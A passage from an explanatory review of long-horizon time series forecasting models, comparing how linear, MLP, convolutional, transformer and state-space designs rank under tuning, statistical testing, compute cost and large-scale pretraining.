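| PedestrianCounts | 0.298 | 0.292 | 0.295 | 0.311 | 0.292 |
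| MotorImagery (brain signals) | 4.592 | 3.775 | 1.692 | 3.649 | 3.869 |
| Average rank, 14 datasets | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

DLinear, the oldest and simplest of the five models, had the lowest error on four datasets and tied for the lowest on a fifth, more than any other model. It also had the worst average rank, because it did badly on several of the other datasets.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of model. On Weather at T = 96, tuning cut DLinear's MSE by 15 per cent, from 0.198 to 0.168. The gap between DLinear and the best model on that dataset, averaged over all horizons, is only 8 per cent. Much of the improvement probably comes from the window length, which was one of the settings tuned.

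Tuning can also reorder a ranking. The benchmark library TSLib reports average scores with and without a hyperparameter search. With the same settings for every model, iTransformer led with an MSE of 0.342, ahead of N-BEATS (0.371) and PatchTST (0.373). After a search for each model, PatchTST led with 0.305, ahead of N-BEATS (0.313) and iTransformer (0.317). N-BEATS, an MLP from 2019, came second both times, yet Brigato and colleagues found that papers introducing new models rarely include it in their comparisons.

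Some of the numbers in the 14-dataset study should be treated with caution. TimeMixer's scores on ETTm2 and Electricity are identical to the last digit, so at least one set must be a copying error. DLinear's average error on ETTh1 is higher than its published 0.423, so an equal search did not reach every model's best performance. On Exchange, all five models have errors more than twice DLinear's published 0.297, and TimeMixer failed to converge, with an average MSE of 33,705.

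The way the search chose its settings may explain some of the trouble on Exchange. Under the usual split, the validation period for Exchange has about 760 days, which gives only 41 forecast windows at T = 720. These windows overlap almost completely, so the lowest validation error is weak evidence of which settings will do well later.

The final version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extends the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 networks, again on 14 datasets. It still concludes that small changes in the experimental set-up can overturn claims of progress.

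### Giving every model the same information

Even after an equal search, models differ in their inputs and in how they share weights, and Moretti and colleagues measured how much these differences matter. Of the models they tested, iTransformer uses calendar covariates in its original form, while PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer don't. On Solar with a 96-step window, adding these covariates to PatchTST lowered its MSE from 0.225 to 0.196, about the same as iTransformer's 0.197. The 12 per cent gap between the original models therefore seems to come from the covariates rather than from iTransformer's attention across variables.

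Local parameters, the weights that belong to a single series, have a similar effect. Crossformer and TimeMixer have some and iTransformer has none. These are the MSEs on Electricity at T = 96, again with a 96-step window:

| | Original configuration | All without local parameters | All with local parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossformer | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.141 |
| TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.180 | 0.151 |
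| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.139 |

iTransformer is last of the three in its original form and first when all three have local parameters. A reader who saw only the first column would probably credit Crossformer's two-stage attention.

To compare the families more directly, Moretti and colleagues built a plain forecaster whose middle part could be an MLP, a TCN, a gated recurrent network (RNN), an ordinary transformer or Pyraformer's pyramid. All versions except the MLP first group the time steps with a convolution that works much like patching. They tuned these models and three published ones, supplied calendar covariates, and added linear regressions with either global or local weights. The table shows the MSE at T = 96, with a window of 336 steps for every dataset except Solar, where the window is 96 steps.

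| | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, global | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.410 | 0.222 |
| Linear regression, local | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.426 | 0.223 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |
| MLP | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.199 |
| TCN | 0.130 | 0.148 | 0.364 | 0.193 |
| RNN | 0.147 | 0.149 | 0.390 | 0.200 |
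| Transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |
| Pyramid attention | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.365 | 0.189 |
| PatchTST | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.345 | 0.197 |

Nonlinear models outperform linear ones on Traffic and Solar. On Traffic, PatchTST's error is 16 per cent below that of global linear regression, and the MLP's is 8 per cent below. Differences between random seeds are far smaller than these gaps.

The choice between nonlinear families matters less. On Traffic, the plain TCN and the plain transformer differ by less than 1 per cent, while PatchTST, which is also a transformer, is 5 per cent better than the plain one. Part of that 5 per cent may come from local parameters. The plain models appear to have them, and in a separate test they made the plain transformer less accurate on Traffic.

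Local linear regression has the lowest MSE on Weather of any model in the table. Weather combines 21 physical quantities, and local regression is the only model that gives each of them completely separate weights. Replacing global weights with local ones reduces the error by 17 per cent on Weather but raises it by 4 per cent on Traffic, where all 862 series measure the same thing.

The ranking on Weather also depends on the error measure. Local regression has an MAE of 0.209, worse than all seven nonlinear models, which range from 0.195 to 0.203. It probably makes fewer large errors and more small ones than they do.

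These results cover only T = 96 on four datasets with strong daily cycles, so they don't show whether the same order holds at 720 steps. Neither the table nor the 2025 comparison of five models includes state-space models, the newest family.

### iTransformer without attention between series

Since iTransformer's distinctive feature is attention between series, Moretti and colleagues replaced that attention with an MLP, which left each series on its own. The MSEs are again for T = 96:

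| | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With attention between series | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.393 | 0.208 |
| With an MLP instead | 0.149 | 0.171 | 0.390 | 0.194 |

Attention between series made no difference on three datasets and made forecasts worse on Solar. This conflicts with the original iTransformer ablation, in which removing attention raised the average error on Traffic by about 8 per cent.

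The two experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain the conflict. The original experiment removed attention without replacing it, which made the network smaller. iTransformer's released code also treats each calendar covariate as an extra token, so a version without attention can't pass the hour or weekday to the series. Some of the 8 per cent may therefore come from the calendar information.

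Links between series may still improve forecasts despite the new result, perhaps mainly at short horizons, as with the two river gauges. The test included neither short horizons nor the PEMS road-traffic data, where iTransformer had its largest published lead.

### Which data favour which family?

Two large benchmarks offer rules for choosing a model. TFB (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares 22 statistical, classical machine-learning and deep-learning methods on 25 multivariate datasets and 8,068 single series, with up to eight settings per method. It concludes that linear models do better on data with rising trends or changing distributions, and transformers do better with marked patterns such as seasonality. BasicTS+ (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares 28 models on 14 datasets. For long horizons, it fixes T at 336, tries four window lengths and reports the best result. It also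 recommends transformers for data with clear, stable patterns, and finds that simpler models do about as well when the patterns are unclear.

Brigato and colleagues tested this rule with DLinear and PatchTST. They used Exchange as an example of data with unclear patterns, as BasicTS+ does, and PedestrianCounts as an example of data with clear ones. PatchTST had the lower error on both datasets at T = 96, whereas under the rule DLinear should have had the lower error on Exchange.

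The disagreement is partly due to the choice of transformer. The BasicTS+ comparison that supports the rule left out PatchTST, although PatchTST performed about as well as the linear models in the benchmark's full results. Early transformers do poorly on Exchange, but that is little evidence about how a model that normalises each window would perform. Two datasets are also too few to establish a rule in either direction, and the new evidence from Exchange is weak because the errors there are unusually high.

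DLinear and PatchTST also differ in normalisation, which is not apparent from the labels "linear" and "transformer". On ETTh2, DLinear's error in the tuned comparison was 28 per cent higher than PatchTST's, although the dataset has a drifting level and so should suit DLinear by the TFB rule. However, Toner and Darlow's tests showed that a linear regression with instance normalisation matches PatchTST on this dataset at T = 720. How a model handles changing levels probably matters more on such data than whether it has attention.

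Studies also disagree on when to use a cross-variable model. Both benchmark papers recommend one only if the series are strongly similar, but Brigato and colleagues found no link between similarity and whether iTransformer or PatchTST did better. They measured similarity by the share of variance that a single common component explains.

However, that measure is a poor guide to the question. Two identical series are perfectly similar, but neither helps to forecast the other. Two of the 14 datasets, KDDCup2018 and PedestrianCounts, contain only one series, so their explained share is 100 per cent by definition and there are no other series to attend to. MotorImagery has the lowest share, 30.5 per cent, yet iTransformer had by far its largest lead there. A more useful measure would show whether the past of one series improves the forecast of another beyond what the other's own past provides.

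### A clear ranking on financial prices

At least one controlled comparison found more than a near-tie. In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, Saidd (2026) trained nine models on the hourly prices of four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices. The models used windows of 24 and 96 hours to forecast 4 and 24 hours ahead, much shorter horizons than in the usual benchmarks. Saidd tuned each model with five trials on one asset per class, then used the chosen settings for the whole class. Every final model was trained with three seeds, and the study had 918 runs in total.

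The table gives each model's average rank by root mean squared error (RMSE) over the 24 combinations of asset and horizon.

| Model | Family | Average rank | Times best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | Convolutional | 1.33 | 18 |
| PatchTST | Transformer | 2.00 | 3 |
| iTransformer | Transformer | 3.67 | 0 |
| TimeXer | Transformer | 4.29 | 0 |
| DLinear | Linear | 4.96 | 0 |
| N-HiTS | MLP | 5.25 | 3 |
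| TimesNet | Convolutional | 7.71 | 0 |
| Autoformer | Transformer | 7.83 | 0 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 7.96 | 0 |

The ranking was much the same at both horizons, and 33 of the 36 pairwise differences between models were significant. But no family came out ahead: the convolutional models came first and seventh, and the transformers ranged from second to eighth.

The lead at the top is also small. ModernTCN's average RMSE was 0.07 per cent below PatchTST's on cryptocurrencies, 0.9 per cent on currencies and 0.7 per cent on indices. None of the nine models could predict better than chance whether the price would rise or fall. On average they got the direction right 50.08 per cent of the time.

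The study doesn't compare the models with a forecast that repeats the last price, but the growth of their errors gives a hint. If prices follow a random walk whose hourly steps have variance σ², that naive forecast has an average squared error over h hours of

σ²·(1 + 2 + … + h)/h = σ²·(h + 1)/2

If prices follow a random walk with hourly variance σ², repeating the last price gives a mean squared error of 2.5σ² over 4 hours and 12.5σ² over 24, so the RMSE grows by a factor of √5, or 124 per cent. ModernTCN's RMSE grew by 121 to 122 per cent on the three assets for which Saidd gives details, and PatchTST's by 122 to 125 per cent. The two best models may therefore have done little more than repeat the last price, and the ranking may largely reflect how closely each model came to doing so.

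Normalisation could explain much of the ranking. PatchTST and the selected versions of ModernTCN normalise each window, which makes it easy for their forecasts to stay near the last price. The LSTM, whose description mentions no such step, had errors up to 33 times those of the best model. A network trained on old prices has trouble predicting price levels outside its training data. The LSTM's large errors also inflate the study's headline estimate that architecture explains 99.9 per cent of the variance in error. Rescaling the errors within each asset and horizon lowers that share to 48 per cent, or to 68 per cent if the LSTM is excluded.

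### How a comparison can produce a false winner

A comparison can favour one model if the models get different input windows, as in the original comparison of linear models with transformers, or if they all get the same short window. The TimesNet paper fixed the window at 96 steps for all models for fairness, although Zeng and colleagues had already found that linear models underfit on short windows. Brigato and colleagues traced the effect through later papers. Those that did not tune DLinear list its error on Weather, for forecasts 96 steps ahead, as 0.195 or 0.196, compared with 0.176 in the original paper. Abdelmalak notes that most methods are still compared using 96-step windows.

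*Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) still fixes the window at 96 and reports that its model, SIGMA, is best in 55 of 80 settings. Eight datasets and four horizons make 32 combinations, so the total of 80 apparently counts MSE and MAE separately and treats the average over horizons as a fifth horizon. A model that does well on one dataset can therefore get ten wins from it. It would be fairer to choose each model's window from the same list of lengths, using validation data.

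In the tuned comparison of five models, the choice of datasets can easily determine which model appears best. A paper that tested only ETTm2, AustraliaRainfall and KDDCup2018 could report that DLinear won on every dataset. PatchTST would win on all of ETTh1, ETTm1 and PedestrianCounts, and TimeXer on all of Weather, Exchange and the brain-signal dataset TDBrain.

A single dataset with large errors can also dominate an average over datasets. Over all 14 datasets, iTransformer's average MSE is 0.570, 20 per cent below TimeXer's 0.712. Without MotorImagery, iTransformer's lead shrinks to less than 1 per cent (0.483 against 0.486). If BenzeneConcentration is also removed, TimeXer has the lower average.

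Grouping similar datasets also changes the win rate. In the original iTransformer results, the model won 33 per cent of the individual settings by MSE. Averaging over horizons and treating the four ETT datasets as one raised this to 71 per cent. There is a reasonable case for merging the ETT datasets, since they describe only two electrical transformers.

**Horizons.** Brigato and colleagues left out one horizon at a time on six datasets (the four ETT sets, Weather and Exchange) and averaged the MSE over the other three:

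| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 |
| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

TimeXer wins the first two rows, DLinear the third and iTransformer the last. DLinear's win looks doubtful, because its four averages imply an MSE of 0.684 at T = 336 but only 0.471 at T = 720, and error should not fall that much at a longer horizon. Either DLinear failed in some runs at T = 336, or the last two numbers in its column were swapped. If they were swapped, PatchTST would win the third row, and there would still be three different winners. The rankings in the large benchmarks could also depend on the choice of horizon, since BasicTS+ reports only T = 336 and TFB bases its advice about types of data on T = 96.

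Informer's released code, which many later projects adapted, processes the test windows in batches and discards the last batch if it is incomplete. ETTh1 has 2,161 test windows at T = 720. With a batch size of 32, the code discards 17 of them, and with a batch size of 128, it discards 113. On ILI at T = 24, it discards 10 and 42 of the 170 windows at the same two batch sizes. Models with different batch sizes are therefore scored on different data, and the missing windows are always the most recent ones, whose conditions may differ most from the training period. Scoring every window removes the problem.

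Suppose that 5 per cent of the test windows contain an unusual event. Model A has an MSE of 0.10 on ordinary windows and 2.0 on unusual ones, while model B has 0.11 and 1.7. The overall average is 0.195 for A and 0.190 for B, so B ranks higher on the benchmark even though A is more accurate on the ordinary windows, which make up 95 per cent of the test set. Which model is better depends on whether the user cares more about ordinary or unusual windows.

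Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto therefore recommend reporting how errors are distributed over individual windows, and separately checking whether a forecast keeps the right trend and seasonal pattern and whether it helps with the decision that depends on it. Their argument is strongest where the cost of errors is known, as when a grid operator can say what an underestimate of peak demand costs. It is harder to apply to outliers. They suggest that a forecast which smooths over isolated outliers may represent the series better than its MSE indicates, but someone has to decide which values are outliers, and a model's designer could use the same argument to excuse real mistakes.

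### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

To test whether any model was reliably better, Brigato and colleagues ranked the models on each dataset and applied the Friedman test. They included a sixth model, iPatch, their own combination of iTransformer and PatchTST. With n datasets, k models and average ranks R_j, the test statistic is

χ² = [12n / (k(k + 1))] · Σ_j (R_j − (k + 1)/2)²

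If all k models are equally good, each average rank should be near (k + 1)/2, which is 3.5 for the six models here. The average ranks ranged from 3.07 for iPatch to 3.71 for DLinear and iTransformer. These ranks give a test statistic of 1.14 and a p-value of 0.95, so six equally good models would produce rank differences at least this large about 95 per cent of the time. iPatch had the best average rank and the second-best average error, so by the field's usual standards it would have looked like the new best model.

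A p-value of 0.95 means that these 14 datasets provide no evidence of a consistent order among the models, not that the models have a 95 per cent probability of being equal. Fourteen datasets are also too few to detect some meaningful differences reliably. Suppose one model has the lower error on 70 per cent of all datasets of this kind, which would be useful to know. The simplest test, the sign test, counts wins, and with 14 datasets a model needs 12 wins for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The better model would win that many only about 16 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require around 50 datasets.

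Brigato and colleagues report a significant difference between only one pair of models, iPatch and iTransformer. iPatch won 11 to 3, with a reported p-value of 0.05, though the exact two-sided value is 0.057. This was also the most extreme result among 15 pairs, and one like it can easily arise by chance in that many comparisons. The result therefore only weakly supports their claim that iPatch improves on iTransformer.

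The financial study's pairwise tests within each asset class could not have found a significant difference. Each class has only eight combinations of asset and horizon, and the smallest p-value that eight paired results can give is 0.0078. After correction for 36 comparisons, the most extreme pair needs a p-value below 0.0014. The overall test for each class was highly significant, but no pair within any class was, which Saidd rightly attributes to the sample size.

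With all 24 combinations, the same study could detect differences of well under 1 per cent, because the models ranked in nearly the same order almost every time. But the 24 results are less independent than the test assumes, because each asset appears twice and share indices tend to rise and fall together. In the other study, whose 14 datasets range from rainfall to brain signals, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next.

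Ranks also ignore the size of the differences. DLinear's 28 per cent higher error on ETTh2 hardly varied between random seeds, so the difference on that dataset is real and matters to anyone forecasting similar data. The overall test doesn't detect it because DLinear did better than PatchTST on other datasets. To show that two models are equally good in practice, researchers would have to fix a margin in advance, such as 2 per cent, and show that the difference lies within it, which the Friedman test can't do however high its p-value.

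## What does each family cost to run?

Well-configured models from different families often score within a few per cent of each other, so it can be reasonable to choose between them by the computing resources they need. Linear models need the least in most measurements. In one recent comparison, an MLP, a convolutional network and patch-based transformers took about one and a half to two times as long to train as a linear model. The early sparse and frequency-based transformers rarely saved time, because the usual benchmarks are too small for their better scaling to matter. Scaling starts to matter with windows of several thousand steps or datasets with several thousand variables.

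### How cost grows with L, T and C

The table shows how the computation in one layer grows when the model's width and other settings stay fixed. S is the distance between the starts of neighbouring patches, and k is the length of a convolution's filter. The early transformers merge all series into one token per time step and process about n = L + T steps, so C affects only their input and output layers.

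| Design | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention over time steps | n² | n² |
| Sparse attention: LogTrans, Informer | n·log n | n·log n |
| Sparse attention: Pyraformer | L | L |
| Frequency domain: Autoformer | n·log n | n·log n |
| Frequency domain: FEDformer | n in theory, n·log n with an FFT | n |
| Patch attention within each series (PatchTST) | C·(L/S)² | C·(L/S)² |
| Attention between whole series (iTransformer) | C² | C² |
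| Attention between all patches of all series | (C·L/S)² | (C·L/S)² |
| Linear model with shared weights | C·L·T | L·T + C·(L + T) |
| MLP with hidden layers of fixed width | C·(L + T) | C·(L + T) |
| Convolution over time | C·L·k | C·L |
| State-space scan over time | C·L | C·L |
| State-space scan over variables | C | C |

PatchTST and most convolutional models also end in a linear layer whose compute grows as C·L·T. Using a more efficient mechanism earlier in the model does not reduce that layer's compute.

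DLinear's two maps from 96 to 720 steps each have 69,120 weights and 720 constants, or 139,680 parameters in total. Applying them to all 321 customers in the Electricity dataset takes about 44 million multiplications.

The cost of attention depends mostly on the choice of token. These are the comparisons that one attention head makes in one layer on Traffic, with L = 336:

| Tokens | Number of tokens | Comparisons |
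|---|---|---|
| Time steps, all series merged | 336 | 112,896 |
| Whole series | 862 | 743,044 |
| Patches, each series separately | 862 × 42 | 1,520,568 |
| Time steps, each series separately | 862 × 336 | 97,316,352 |
| All patches of all series together | 36,204 | 1,310,729,616 |

Attention between whole series makes more comparisons than PatchTST only if the number of series exceeds the square of the number of patches per series. With 42 patches, the threshold is 1,764 series, about twice the number in Traffic. With a 96-step window, PatchTST has only 12 patches per series, and the threshold falls to 144 series.

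### Why the "efficient" transformers were not faster

Zeng and colleagues measured the practical efficiency of DLinear and five transformers on Electricity, with L = 96 and T = 720. The plain transformer uses full attention and outputs the whole horizon in one pass. They timed each trained model making forecasts on an NVIDIA Titan XP graphics card and averaged the times over five runs.

| | Multiply-add operations | Parameters | Time | Memory |
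|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.04 billion | 0.14 million | 0.4 ms | 687 MiB |
| Plain transformer | 4.03 billion | 13.6 million | 26.8 ms | 6,091 MiB |
| Informer | 3.93 billion | 14.4 million | 49.3 ms | 3,869 MiB |
| Autoformer | 4.41 billion | 14.9 million | 164.1 ms | 7,607 MiB |
| Pyraformer | 0.80 billion | 241.4 million | 3.4 ms | 7,017 MiB |
| FEDformer | 4.41 billion | 20.7 million | 40.5 ms | 4,143 MiB |

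Three of the four transformers designed to be efficient were slower than the plain one. Informer and FEDformer used about a third less memory, but the plain transformer already fitted in the GPU's memory. Pyraformer was the exception on speed, taking an eighth of the plain transformer's time, but its output layer alone has 236.7 million weights, or 1,024 for each of the 231,120 values in the forecast.

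One reason for the disappointing times is that attention scores are a small part of the work when the sequence is short. A standard layer of width D multiplies each of its n tokens by about 12D² weights, which belong to the query, key, value and output matrices and the MLP. The scores and weighted averages take another 2n²D multiplications. The quadratic part's share of the total is

2n²D / (12nD² + 2n²D) = n / (n + 6D)

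With D = 512, this share is 3 per cent for 96 tokens and 20 per cent for the 768 tokens in the decoder at T = 720. It reaches half only at 3,072 tokens. Informer skips about 70 per cent of the scores for a 96-step window, which saves just 2 per cent of the arithmetic in such a layer. With patching, the window must be longer before the share reaches half. With D = 128 and a new patch every 8 steps, that takes 768 patches, or a window of 6,144 steps, more than eight months of hourly data.

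The steps that select what to compute, such as Informer's ranking of queries and Autoformer's ranking of lags, can easily take more time than they save. Each step needs its own GPU routines, called kernels, which take time to start and to move data through memory. Full attention consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently. Autoformer needs 9 per cent more multiply-add operations than the plain transformer but takes six times as long, so most of the extra time probably comes from these overheads.

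Starting a kernel can take longer than running it. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), AI agents rewrote attention kernels and made short tasks, which had taken 50 to 100 microseconds, run twice as fast. Most of the gain came from the software that launches the kernels, while the kernels themselves ran at about the same speed. Copying data once from the GPU to the CPU had taken about 38 microseconds per call.

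### Training time and memory in recent tests

Moretti and colleagues plotted error against time per training batch for the models in their controlled comparison. The table gives the values from one of these plots, for Electricity with L = 336, T = 96 and 512 examples per batch. They trained the models on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 40 GB of memory.

| | Time per batch | GPU memory | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
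| DLinear | 18.9 ms | 616 MB | 0.140 |
| MLP | 27.6 ms | 628 MB | 0.129 |
| TCN | 29.9 ms | 1,217 MB | 0.130 |
| PatchTST | 34.3 ms | 1,446 MB | 0.125 |
| Plain transformer | 36.7 ms | 1,943 MB | 0.129 |
| RNN | 36.7 ms | 3,635 MB | 0.147 |
| Pyramid attention | 41.7 ms | 2,559 MB | 0.129 |
| TimeMixer | 97.6 ms | 2,302 MB | 0.129 |

(An appendix to the paper gives the RNN's error as 0.127 instead.)

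The MLP seems to offer the best trade-off between accuracy and computing resources. It takes 46 per cent longer than DLinear, but uses almost no extra memory and has an 8 per cent lower error. PatchTST lowers the error by a further 3 per cent, but takes 24 per cent longer than the MLP and uses more than twice the memory. Pyramid attention takes 14 per cent longer than full attention and uses 32 per cent more memory, for the same error. Both versions work on patch-like tokens, so pyramid attention has few comparisons to skip.

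The gap between linear models and transformers is also much smaller here. On the Titan XP, the plain transformer took 67 times as long as DLinear to make a forecast, while here it takes about twice as long per training batch. The models and tasks differ, and every training step also takes some fixed time, however small the model.

Speed rankings don't always carry over between studies. TimeMixer is the slowest model in the table, although its time per batch varied greatly. But *A foundation model with multi-variate parallel attention to generate neuronal activity* (2025) found that TimeMixer trained faster than both PatchTST and a plain transformer on ETTh1, ETTh2 and Weather with 96-step windows.

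A linear model isn't always the quickest to train. On the synthetic data of *Benchmarking M-LTSF* (2025), RLinear took 225 seconds per training epoch, S-Mamba 219, iTransformer 216 and Autoformer only 75. This RLinear had 7.5 million parameters, more than iTransformer's 6.4 million. The first three models have very different designs but took nearly the same time, which suggests that something they shared, perhaps data loading, limited their speed.

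When *FusAD* (2025) lengthened the window on ETTm2, training time rose for PatchTST, a transformer, while ModernTCN, a convolutional model, mainly needed more memory.

Models that combine series can require much more compute. To limit this, Moretti and colleagues shortened the window to 96 steps and used batches of 32, so the next table isn't comparable with the previous one. Time and MSE are for T = 96.

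| | Time per batch | Memory, T = 96 | Memory, T = 720 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP + attention between series | 40.2 ms | 1,163 MB | 1,358 MB | 0.140 |
| iTransformer | 50.8 ms | 1,729 MB | 1,872 MB | 0.148 |
| Pyramid attention + attention between series | 96.4 ms | 7,823 MB | 7,940 MB | 0.139 |
| Crossformer | 138.0 ms | 5,703 MB | 39,527 MB | 0.136 |
| ModernTCN | 145.4 ms | 10,620 MB | 10,857 MB | 0.141 |

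Crossformer takes more than three times as long as the simple MLP version and has a 3 per cent lower error. Its memory use also grows sevenfold as the horizon lengthens and nearly fills the GPU at T = 720, probably because its decoder keeps tokens for every future segment of every series. Moretti and colleagues report no accuracy for Crossformer at T = 720 on Electricity or Traffic, or for ModernTCN on Traffic beyond T = 96, because those runs exceeded their computing budget.

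### Exact attention without the large table

FlashAttention avoids storing the n × n table of scores but, unlike the early sparse designs, computes the same result as full attention. As *AVO* (2026) describes the method, it processes the keys in blocks and keeps a running result for each query. This consists of the highest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (s) and the partial output. After each new block,

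m′ = max(m, highest score in the block)

s′ = e^(m − m′)·s + Σ e^(score − m′)

and the partial output is rescaled in the same way. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0 in the first block and 0 in the second. The sum is 1.135 after the first block and 1.271 after the second, so the first key gets a weight of 1/1.271 = 0.79, as with an ordinary softmax.

With FlashAttention, time still grows as n² in the number of tokens n, but memory grows only as n because the full table of attention scores is never stored. In a transformer with eight heads that treats each time step of each series as a token, ordinary attention would need 1.16 GB per layer to store the scores for one 336-step window of Electricity, at four bytes per score. Patching also reduces this memory, since the scores for 42 patches per series take only 18 MB.

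FlashAttention first appeared in 2022, and new versions followed in 2023, 2024 and 2026 (*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, 2026). The latest, FlashAttention-4, is designed for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. On these chips, the softmax's exponentials and the movement of data within the chip now limit attention's speed, rather than matrix multiplication (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further average speedup of 7.3 per cent in tests on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. Forecasting models usually compare only a few dozen patches or a few hundred series, so the overhead of launching GPU kernels will probably hide most of these gains on the standard benchmarks.

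A state-space model may still take less time and memory than fast attention. Wang and colleagues, who developed S-Mamba, put a one-way Mamba in place of the encoder layers in three transformers, including one with FlashAttention. This reduced training time and memory use with 96-step windows. Because Mamba replaced whole encoder layers, some of the saving may come from removing parts other than attention. In their main efficiency test, on an RTX 3090, S-Mamba usually took less time and memory than the transformers, but RLinear took the least.

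### Thousands of variables

For iTransformer, the formula for the quadratic share applies with n = C. With D = 512, the share is 22 per cent for Traffic's 862 series and 87 per cent for 20,000 series. With 20,000 series, one head compares 400 million pairs, and the choice between quadratic and linear designs has a large effect on compute.

*U-Cast* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 16 datasets with 1,105 to 20,000 variables. Its model uses C/r learned queries to gather information from the C series, which reduces time and memory by a factor of r compared with iTransformer. The model had the lowest MSE on 12 datasets, and its error was on average 15 per cent below iTransformer's. On 14 of the 16 datasets, however, its MSE was at most 7 per cent lower than that of the best of three variable-independent models. The largest gain over those models was on a simulated epidemic, where the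 MSE was 0.007 against 0.025.

Whether a model is practical depends on more than the number of variables. DUET, which groups similar series, has a score for the 20,000-variable dataset, where the horizon is 7 steps. It has no score for two datasets with 5,162 and 7,491 variables and horizons of 336 and 168 steps, presumably because those runs needed too much memory or time.

Some ways of linking series need less memory. In *Channel-Dependent State Space Model for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied the number of series in the Traffic dataset, duplicating them to reach 1,724. Peak memory grew roughly in proportion to the number of series for S-Mamba and their own model, Chameleon, but much faster for DUET and another cross-variable model, TimeFilter.

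These links improve accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. When Wu and colleagues removed them from Chameleon, the average MSE rose by 121 per cent on a simulated chaotic system and 27 per cent on PEMS08, a road-traffic dataset with 170 sensors. It rose by 4 per cent on Solar, 2 per cent on Traffic and less than 1 per cent on ETTh2 and ETTm2. *MICA* (2026), which adds attention between series with complexity linear in C and L, reports that error fell by 5.4 per cent on average and by at most 25.4 per cent.

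The extra computation for attention between series often doesn't make iTransformer more accurate, even with windows longer than 96 steps. With a 336-step window and T = 96, Moretti and colleagues got lower errors on all four datasets without this attention. With a 720-step window, it reduced the error on Traffic (from 0.357 to 0.353) and Solar (from 0.182 to 0.175), but not on Electricity or Weather.

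## Does large-scale pretraining change the ranking?

Since 2024, researchers have trained forecasters on many datasets at once and applied them to new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting). Patch transformers have the best published scores among these models. On GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, the best recurrent and state-space models score within about 7 per cent of them. Training data and method seem to explain the gaps at least as much as architecture does.

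### What changes with more data

The training period of the Electricity dataset holds about 5.9 million values. Google trained TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million parameters, on more than a trillion real and synthetic values (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*). A model that would overfit a single benchmark dataset can use its capacity on a collection of that size. The gains from enlarging the model diminish, though. In results collected in *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), enlarging the transformer Toto 2.0 from 4 to 313 million parameters lowered its error by 7 per cent, and a further increase to 2.5 billion lowered it by only 1 per cent.

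The task changes too. A model trained on Electricity alone can store that dataset's daily and weekly cycles in its weights, but a pretrained model has to infer from the window what kind of series it has been given. Petralia and colleagues describe this as averaging over every process f that could have produced the window:

p(future | window) = ∫ p(future | window, f) · p(f | window) df

The earlier example with weights of 0.9 and −0.9 has only two processes. If the products of neighbouring values add up to S = 1, the process with weight 0.9 has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)) = 0.86, and the best forecast is (0.86 − 0.14)·0.9·x_t, or about 0.64·x_t, which matches the tanh formula. As the window grows, one process usually becomes nearly certain.

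Pretrained models use long windows. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) cut the history to 512 steps on 70 forecasting tasks. The error rose by 15 per cent for both TimesFM-2.5 and Toto 1.0 and by 6 per cent for Moirai 2.0, with no clear change for Chronos-Bolt. Some of the benefit must come from averaging out noise and covering longer cycles, as in linear models.

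### What survives of each family

TimesFM-3 cuts each series into patches of 32 steps and alternates attention over time with attention across series, much like Crossformer's two stages. Earlier versions forecast one patch at a time and fed it back as input. TimesFM-3 switches from this iterated forecasting to direct forecasting by appending masked placeholder patches for the whole horizon and filling them all in one pass. Chronos-2, from Amazon, uses both kinds of attention in every block and lets patches attend forwards as well as backwards. The first Moirai joined the patches of all series into one long sequence, which left less room for each series' history. Moirai 2.0 switched to generating patches in order.

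Patches and per-series normalisation are therefore still in use, but no longer with the sparse and frequency-based attention of 2019 to 2022. PatchTST-FM, developed by IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, does not modify attention for time series. Red Hat Research Quarterly reports that the model matched or beat leading specialised models on two benchmarks, using only public training data and known techniques.

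Tiny Time Mixers, also from IBM, replace attention with MLPs that combine information from patches and across series. IBM Research says in *IBM’s newest time-series models cover a full range of enterprise prediction tasks* that the third version, TTM-r3, is 15 to 50 times faster than the best competing models and runs well without a GPU. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists it as fifth among pretrained models on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard on 9 April 2026, when Chronos-2 was first.

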